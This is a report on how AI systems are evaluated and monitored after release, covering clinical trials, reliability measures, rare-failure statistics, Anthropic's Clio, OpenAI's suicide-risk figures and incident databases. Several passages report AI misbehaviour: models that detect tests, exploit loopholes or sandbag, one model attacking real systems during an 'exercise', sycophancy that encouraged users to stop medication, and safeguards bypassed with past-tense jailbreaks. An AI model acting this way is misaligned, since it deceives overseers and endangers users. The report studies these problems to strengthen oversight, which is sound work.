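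Good advice may also fail to change what professionals do. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of AI software that alerts clinicians to possible mistakes. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the software's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases. The trial found no evidence that the software changed prescribing, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. For correct antibiotic use, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.48 (a serious worsening) to 1.55 (a sizeable improvement).

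### A study of 300,000 calls

Bengio and colleagues cite another medical example of the evaluation gap, a study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions". The callers in these interactions were nurses and doctors testing a product, not patients.

*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* had 6,234 US clinicians check an AI system's output. Hippocratic AI, which makes the system, says it hired the clinicians to test it with over 307,038 "test calls", and it separately counts 1.85 million calls with patients. A later paper on the system, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), gives slightly different totals and places the study before real-world deployment.

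The study therefore can't show how a system that passed its tests then performed with patients. At most, it shows that a very large test with human callers finds problems that exam questions miss. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* concludes that thorough validation before deployment can ensure safety, which is nearly the opposite of what Bengio and colleagues conclude. That also goes too far, because a nurse knows which symptoms to mention, and many of the Oxford participants did not. Comparing error rates in the test calls and the patient calls would test both conclusions much better.

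### Right once and right every time

A test usually reports how often a model succeeds on a single try, but people who use it every day need it to succeed repeatedly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

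On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Small differences in single-try scores became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on 16 in a row.

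If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would answer correctly on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). GPT-6.2 Astra, which has that single-try score, did so 92.4% of the time because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions that it failed only sometimes. A developer can find a consistent error with one try if the test includes that question, but an intermittent error can be missed in testing and appear later in use.

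It is hard to make sure a test includes the questions that reveal a model's failures. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, while the other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers. Safety tests have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that people can get past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

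These scores do not estimate error rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. That makes the exam harder for models than typical requests. The best models scored higher on a single try than individual people, who answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Mistakes such as miscounting mugs also cause no harm. The study is still relevant because it shows that a respectable average can hide a lot about how a model performs.

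### Systems that change after the test

Kelly and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. When they lowered it from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers in a row fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell from 67.6% at its highest setting to 35.3% at low effort, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 2.5 points. A company that chooses low effort to save money may therefore be using a much less reliable system than the one with the published score, and it would have to run its own test to find out how much less reliable.

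Deployers can also change a model's tone. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed. A company that makes a companion chatbot friendlier could therefore rerun the usual tests without detecting the increase in errors.

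Other changes come from the software around the model. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a deployed system often combines several models with data sources and other automated systems, any of which can fail. Giving a model new access can also increase the harm it does. Grok's ability to alter photographs became much more harmful once X let it post the results publicly, and Claude's hacking exercises became dangerous when a mistake connected them to the internet.

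Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real health questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people change how they ask questions as they get used to a model.

Some harms also take longer to develop than most tests last. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites a case in which a chatbot validated a user's thoughts of homicide over more than 5,000 messages, and others in which chatbots reinforced psychotic beliefs over weeks. It argues for simulating long conversations based on documented cases. Such simulations would cover far more than a single question does, but the Oxford results are a reason for caution about simulated people.

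### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test and cut pollution until it ended. Volkswagen's software was designed to do this, but an AI model may do it without anyone planning it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. In experiments, some have also performed below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a safety test will look safer than it is, and one that sandbags on a test of dangerous skills will look less capable than it is.

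Nobody has a good estimate of how much a model's beliefs about its situation distort published results. Bengio and colleagues caution that odd behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use. A model can also do real harm during what it treats as an exercise. Claude Mythos 5, which had been told it was in an exercise, attacked real systems while interpreting the evidence in ways that let it continue. Testers therefore need to know what the model believed about its situation as well as what it did.

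### The arithmetic of scale

A system that gives no dangerous replies in 10,000 test conversations may still give some in use, because 10,000 conversations may be a tiny fraction of a day's use.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

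If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is three per 10,000 conversations. If people have 10 million conversations a day with the system, that rate would mean up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need to run about 30 million tests without a failure, which equals three days of use.

The figure of 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number of failures could be zero. Not every failure causes harm, since someone may ignore a dangerous reply. But the limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and when they don't, the real number can be far higher.

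For example, if one conversation in a thousand is a long exchange with someone in crisis and the test includes none, the clean result provides no evidence about 10,000 conversations every day. The samples also need to be independent. If the developer asked 100 questions 100 times each, the test sampled only 100 questions. For failures that depend on the question, n is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 300,000 conversations a day.

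Testers can partly make up for a small number of test conversations by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A thousand such attempts may find more problems than a million ordinary conversations would. But testers can't use the results to estimate how often problems will occur in use, because nobody knows how often real users will try the same things. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no problems does not mean the risk is low, especially when the red team had little time or access.

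### Predicting rare failures before release

Some researchers try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method that estimates how likely each question is to produce a dangerous reply. A question with a one in 100,000 chance of producing one would probably look safe after a thousand tries, but researchers can often estimate that chance from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible words.

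They then look at the riskiest questions in the sample. The highest risk tends to rise in a regular pattern as the sample grows, and the researchers extend that pattern to the number of questions expected after release. Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The method still needs a sample that resembles real use, because a new group of users with a new kind of request could break the pattern.

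Replaying past conversations makes a test more like real use. The developer removes identifying details from the conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI described tests of this kind in December 2025. They contain the vague, incomplete messages that people actually send, and they are harder for a model to distinguish from real use. But the old model shaped the earlier part of each conversation, and the user never responds to the new reply. Replays also leave out people who will start using the new model only because it can do something the old one couldn't.

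A developer can learn more by releasing the system gradually. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe silent shadow trials, in which a system runs alongside real work without affecting it, followed by pilots in clinics and staged release to larger groups. Each step is closer to real use and puts more people at risk, so testing becomes hard to distinguish from monitoring. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating monitoring as a continuing statistical test of whether a system stays within set limits. Someone has to define those limits first, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program used in US courts to predict reoffending. Journalists and the developer reached opposite conclusions about its fairness because they defined fairness differently.

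### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

Researchers can also start from harm and look for its cause. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could plausibly have done so, and assigns a main cause to each.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and context, such as a product unsuitable for a child's age or a breach of rules | 779 | 59% |
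| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour, such as unreliability or invented facts | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but can't by itself anticipate the kinds of harm most often documented for children. The counts are consistent with that conclusion. The paper's title claims more than the counts support, because the study ran no benchmarks and did not record whether the systems involved had passed any. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 1,331 cases involved a system that was "safe by benchmark".

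The classification is also uncertain. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, and on a sample of 150 their agreement about causes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By convention, researchers want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The disagreements may affect the table less than this score suggests. The coders had most trouble telling a breach of social expectations from a breach of rules, and improper use from malicious use, and the two categories in each pair share a row.

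A bigger problem is that the deployment row includes harms that could be counted as model behaviour. It has 146 cases of overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, among them the death of Sewell Setzer III, yet how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager is arguably the model's behaviour. If all 146 cases moved, deployment would still lead by 633 to 342, which is less than two to one. Each incident is also assigned only one cause, so the totals don't show such overlaps. When a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues coded the case as a reliability failure, although they blame its severity on the lack of a human check before armed officers responded.

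Tests can also catch some deployment failures. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which the study classes as a deployment problem. A Washington Post journalist exposed it by testing the chatbot, and Snap could have run the same test before release.

The sample, which includes 1,143 cases from the OECD's incident monitor, also favours sudden and shocking events because most of the material comes from news and legal reports. It excludes failures that developers caught before release, since these never became incidents. The small share of cases blamed on model behaviour could therefore mean that testing models does little to prevent harm to children, or that it already prevents much of it. The study's data don't show which explanation is right.

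### What tests do better than monitoring

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues that testing can give a warning before anyone is hurt, when repairs are also cheaper and can be more extensive. Early warning matters most for harms that have never happened. If nobody has yet used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, monitoring will show zero attacks both for a safe model and for a dangerous one that no capable attacker has tried.

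A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities supports a stronger conclusion than a high score. If skilled testers with plenty of time can't get a model to write working malware, an ordinary user probably can't either. That conclusion could be wrong if the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging) or if users have better tools than the testers had. But predicting harm from a high score requires more assumptions, because harm also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face.

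Tests are also better at finding causes, because a tester can change one thing and hold the rest constant. In the experiment with warmer chatbots, the researchers could link the extra errors to the training because they compared models with and without it. A company that noticed more bad advice after making its chatbot friendlier would not know whether the training had caused it or the new manner had attracted more troubled users. The Oxford study used random assignment to solve a similar problem. In ordinary life, people who consult a chatbot about their symptoms may differ from people who search the web, so a difference in their health might not be an effect of the chatbot.

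A tester also knows the total number of attempts, including those in which nothing went wrong, and can repeat the same attempts on a new model that day. The FBI knows how many people complained about fraud involving AI, but not how many fraudulent calls failed.

Monitoring can also improve tests. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* gives the example of a US database of medical device incidents, which revealed failures linked to patients' race. The incident reports informed new guidelines on including a fair range of people in trials before approval.

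## What developers can see in their own usage data

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers receives every message its users send. These messages are probably the best record anyone has of how people use AI, but there are far too many for staff to read, and some contain things users would not want a stranger to see. Developers therefore use software to find the conversations that matter.

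### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that sort harmful conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic uses them to detect and block harmful conversations with Claude. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes these classifiers made. They had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5, then grouped similar conversations and identified groups where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed.

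Claude's ratings and the classifiers mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and discussions of monsters' fighting abilities in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged only 31% of a group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes, though some of the rest may have been harmless and Claude may have refused some of the requests. Claude's ratings are an imperfect standard too, but they matched human ratings fairly well on 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84).

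Next, the developer looks for accounts that act together. A single request for search-engine keywords breaks no rule, but Anthropic found a large number of accounts all asking for keywords on one topic, investigated, and removed them for coordinated abuse. Its software compares the meaning of requests, so it can catch accounts that a search for identical phrases would miss. This only works when there are many similar requests. It misses a person who makes one seriously harmful request, or who divides a task among several companies' models so that each company sees only a harmless-looking piece.

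Investigators then read some of the flagged conversations. At Anthropic, only a small number of authorised staff can do this. Investigators can see what a user asked for but have to guess why, so the spies who posed as security testers could pass for defenders. They can also follow a lead well beyond the original flag. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case that began with some AI-generated social media posts. The investigation led to a fake expert institute with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

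If investigators confirm the abuse, the company bans the accounts. Anthropic does not automatically ban users whom software places in a suspicious group, since the group may include innocent people. A ban does not stop the person behind the account. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but Russian operators reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In a scam case from Poipet, Cambodia, OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

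Finally, the company may publish the case or pass it to the authorities. OpenAI says it did both with the Russian operation and an Iranian one that it exposed at the same time. Outsiders rarely learn about cases that a company does not disclose.

### How Clio works

A classifier finds only the kinds of harm its designers thought of. Anthropic built Clio to find uses that nobody had anticipated, without having staff read the conversations. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, Clio works in seven steps:

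1. Summarise. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted overall. It may use two sentences at most and must leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Convert to numbers. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can treat them as points that lie close together.
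3. Group. An algorithm called k-means places k centres among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. This reduces the sum Σ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖², where xᵢ is a point and μᵢ is the centre of its group.
4. Discard small groups. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
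5. Label. A larger model reads 50 summaries from the group and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that it can tell what sets the group apart. It writes a short name and a two-sentence description.
6. Audit. A model scores each description from 1 (it identifies an individual) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information. A description that could fit a few thousand people scores 3, which is acceptable.
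7. Arrange. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and open the interesting ones.

The whole process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues published most of the instructions they gave the models but withheld the value of k, because it could help someone work out how large a coordinated campaign can grow before Clio shows it as a separate group.

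In a test of the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations, an AI auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final group descriptions. The auditor was right 98% of the time on a difficult test set, so it could still miss an occasional leak.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it got 84% right. The researchers think this set was harder partly because the model that generated it tended to avoid producing harmful material. In both tests, they gave Clio the list of broad categories, which made the task easier than having it discover them. The tests covered only whether Clio could identify what a conversation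 was about, not whether it could judge how the AI behaved or how the user felt.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. It ran Clio this way after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

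### From Clio to outside researchers

Anthropic has since used Clio mainly to study work. In February 2025 it launched its Economic Index, based on a sample of about a million conversations from one week, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The fifth edition used data from February 2026 and included traffic from Anthropic's own API, which connects other companies' software to the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. In another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from about 235,000 people.

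In 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside groups (a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR) design their own studies (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received only descriptions and counts of grouped conversations. The Stanford laboratory found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. This finding helps measure exposure, but it doesn't show how the work turned out.

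Independent researchers studying how people use Claude may publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, but the company chose research teams it already knew and reviewed the data before they saw it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that it edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. It edited or removed descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why each time. It left in most descriptions of what those users were trying to do.

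The appendix also warns against using these groups to measure how common a harm is. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. The labelling instructions favour names that describe harm clearly, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up under "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Clio can reveal unexpected uses of Claude, but measuring how often they occur requires a classifier with fixed categories.

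Privacy researchers disagree about how safe the published results are. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio by planting conversations among the ones it analysed. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted, though the share fell when Clio analysed more conversations at once.

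Anthropic considers such an attack extremely difficult on the real service, because an attacker would not know when to plant conversations and few of them would end up in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study in advance. Nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's own system. But the Imperial team worked only from finished results, so its failure is weak evidence about an attacker who can add conversations. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. This will protect privacy better but hide more small-scale misuse from outside researchers.

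### How OpenAI arrived at 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that this is about 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

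OpenAI first wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing what such conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. The company then used a detection system to estimate how often such conversations occur in real use. The 0.15% figure counts people, so someone who raises the subject several times in a week counts once. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this figure includes implicit signs, so the two are not directly comparable.

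Such rare conversations are hard to count by hand. If reviewers read a week of conversations from 10,000 randomly chosen users, they would expect to find about 15 people in this group. Chance alone could easily make the number anything from 7 to 23.

Software can cover far more users, but even a few false alarms can distort the result when the harm is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, because there are so many more healthy people.

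Suppose the true share of users in this group is p. The system detects a fraction s of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else. The share it flags, q, is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

The following table assumes that a system flags 0.15% of users and shows what the true share would be under different error rates. The error rates are illustrative because OpenAI's post does not report its system's error rates or whether the 0.15% is corrected for them.

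| Share of real cases detected | Share of other users wrongly flagged | True share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 0.17% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 50% | None | 0.30% |

If the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, correcting for those errors would cut the estimate by two-thirds. That error rate is easy to reach because people send many messages. A system that wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 would wrongly flag about one in a thousand users who send 100 messages a week.

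The result also depends on how the company defines a conversation that shows suicide risk. Such conversations are hard to identify, because a novelist may write a convincing scene about suicide while a person in danger may only hint at it. OpenAI warns that its estimates may "change materially" as it revises its taxonomies and methods, and that future figures may not be comparable. If the company reported 0.2% next year, readers could not assume that more users were suicidal.

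OpenAI also reports that an update to its model reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. It does not give the starting rate in ordinary use, so outsiders cannot work out how many unsatisfactory replies remain. In a test of difficult conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% of the previous model's. The company cautions that error rates from such tests do not represent ordinary use. The standard is also debatable, since clinicians who rated replies about mental health agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

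### What misuse reports count

OpenAI's misuse reports from 2026 are mostly about propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, covers two sets of accounts that probably came from China. One produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for families' higher electricity prices. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names.

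Hacking is much more prominent in Anthropic's report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The two companies may attract different abusers, or their investigators may look for different things. The reports don't include enough information to tell.

The companies also describe scale differently. OpenAI groups accounts into operations and assesses how much influence each one had. It rated the Russian centre Category 5, and had not disrupted an operation at that level before. Anthropic gives numbers of victims and stolen records for some of its hacking cases. Readers can't use these reports to work out a total for either company or to compare the two.

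Companies leave some details out of their reports for good reasons. Anthropic did not name the organisations that Chinese spies had used Claude to attack, and a full account of how someone evaded a safeguard would help others do the same. But these omissions make the reports hard for outsiders to check.

A developer may see only a small part of an operation. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI mostly saw the Russian operators use ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors rather than propaganda. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that much of the centre's published material seems to have been genuine research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The internal reports are revealing but not very reliable about results. Operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories,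 but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of abuse because it also depends on what share of abusive accounts the developer catches. Suppose 10,000 accounts abuse a service in one year and the developer catches and bans a fifth of them. The next year only 8,000 do, but the developer catches half of them with better tools. Bans double from 2,000 to 4,000 even though the number of abusive accounts falls by a fifth. If bans fell, abusers might have left or learned to hide, or the developer might have cut its investigations team.

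The count of bans also gives too much weight to abuse that is easy to detect. One spammer with a thousand automated accounts can add a thousand bans, while a careful criminal adds one or none.

### What stays out of the developer's view

Clio leaves out customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. The 2026 pilot also excluded all Team, Enterprise and API customers. A homework chatbot built on Claude would normally use the API, so pupils' conversations with it would not have appeared in any of the three studies. For the coding study, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had let it use their data to improve its models, which people with something to hide may be less likely to allow.

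Even when a developer keeps a conversation, it can't see what the user does afterwards. It can't tell, for example, whether a fraudster who asked for a polite letter ever sent it. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's basic limits.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could learn about a company's customers from its usage data, so competition discourages publication even when publishing would serve the public. Bad news about a product can also drive users away. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues named the lack of shared information about data and incidents as a barrier to every kind of monitoring. Several proposals would give outsiders access to company data, but for now companies mostly decide what to release.

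A company with usage data may still not be the first to notice a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it became so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how users complained on social media until OpenAI took notice. The company withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Dai and colleagues point out that the complaints spread partly because the problem was widespread and easy to joke about. A failure that affected only a few people, or was less entertaining to share, might have lasted much longer.

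### Measuring use from outside

Developers of open-weight models usually can't monitor use at all, because the models run on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this makes incidents harder for developers to observe. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a worm (a program that spreads itself between devices), letting it change its strategy as it spread.

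Researchers can instead study what people publish and download. The UK AI Security Institute examined 177,000 agent tools, software that lets an AI model do things such as browse the web or control a computer. According to Matias and Zhang's summary, half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take such actions. Many were for finance and business. This gives regulators some idea of where agents could do damage, without requiring any company to share its logs.

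Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A bank might download a tool once and run it a million times, while an automated system might download a fresh copy every night that nobody uses. The figures also describe what a tool was built to do, but people may use it for something else.

Public collections of conversations provide more detail about what people ask for. One of them, WildChat, was gathered by offering free access to AI assistants. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it and found an unusually large number of requests to write instructions for an image generator. In another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, more people were testing what the models could or would do. Coding was common in both, as it was among Claude's users. These collections can show that a use exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because their contributors are not typical users.

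Dai and colleagues describe a similar study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Anyone reading the forum systematically could have spotted the change almost as it happened, but because most users never post about their conversations, they could not have told what share of ChatGPT's users it involved or whether the new model had caused it.

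## How public incident databases are built and what they miss

People without access to a developer's logs can still collect reports of harms that become public. Three projects do this for all kinds of AI: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). All three rely heavily on the news media, but they turn news into records so differently that AIM has about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

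### From a news story to a record

Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, agreed to let an AI "scribe" transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software reportedly added to her medical record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The broadcaster ABC published her story in August 2026. About five weeks later, someone submitted the article to the AI Incident Database, where it became Incident 1695. The archive's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included the case that September.

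An article like this enters the archive as a "report", meaning a piece of evidence. An editor then decides whether it documents an incident, using five questions from Atherton and McGregor's guide. Did a specific event happen? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the harm? Did someone suffer harm, or come close to it? Is the evidence adequate? To judge the cause, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors do not investigate whether an allegation is true, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

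If a second newspaper covers Green's story, or she sues, the editor adds another report to Incident 1695 and the number of incidents stays the same. If the same scribe falsely records a drug habit for another patient, the editor may file that case as a "variant" of hers (a separate event with the same system and similar causes and harm) rather than as a new incident, so the database can list fewer incidents than there were victims.

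A small group of people collects most of the material. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the archive and found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read.

The OECD's monitor needs no contributors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that software repeats every day:

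1. Event Registry, a news-tracking platform, processes more than 150,000 articles and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
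4. Another model reads three of the articles and writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and the severity of the harm.
5. Software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The final step often fails because the process gathers articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that the process will probably mistake later articles for separate events, and a death that leads to a lawsuit can produce such articles for years. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

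AIM also has a low threshold for hazards. One entry came from an article about how people might use AI for espionage, deepfakes and cyberattacks. According to the model's explanation, which the OECD publishes with the entry, such harms are plausible but nobody has reported one yet. The AI Incident Database's editors would normally leave out a forecast like this.

AIAAIC describes its repository as an independent, public-interest initiative. People curate its entries, as they do at the AI Incident Database, but AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

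| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor (AIM) | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | News articles, and some court filings and posts, from contributors | News articles from Event Registry | Media coverage |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human curators |
| What counts | A specific event with alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | Incidents and controversies |
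| Duplicates | Editors add new reports to the existing incident | Software merges similar summaries but often misses late articles | Curators decide |
| Size in September 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1697 | More than 17,000 incidents and hazards | At least 1,175 incidents that the AI Incident Database lacks |
| Earlier size | Up to 1253 in October 2025 | 14,530 around May 2026 | Just over 850 entries in 2022 |

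The AIAAIC figure for 2026 is inferred from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which pooled all three databases in September 2026. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together contributed 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016. At most 1,697 of those could have come from the AI Incident Database, so at least 1,175 must have come from AIAAIC alone.

AIM's total also depends heavily on its method. When the researchers pooled the three databases, they kept only AIM entries in which harm had occurred and AI had contributed to it, then merged entries about the same event. AIM added 6,129 incidents to those from the other two databases, far fewer than the 17,000 entries on its website.

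### Why the totals grow

The AI Incident Database is growing faster. It issued 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025), 108 from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July.

But at least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, explains why in his *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July. Reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election led him to read the local press and work backwards through older cases that foreign media had mostly ignored. The cluster is a result of his search, and a similar search in another small country might find just as many.

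Many new entries also describe old events. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021 after the facial recognition match described earlier, but her case was not added to the database until mid-2026. A Kansas police lieutenant was arrested in 2022 for tracking his estranged wife with a number-plate reader, and his case was added in September 2026.

AIM's total number of entries rises with the amount of news coverage. The OECD (2025) notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that some account for a growing share of coverage, while others come and go or decline. A theme's share can fall even while the related harm grows, if journalists write more about other topics.

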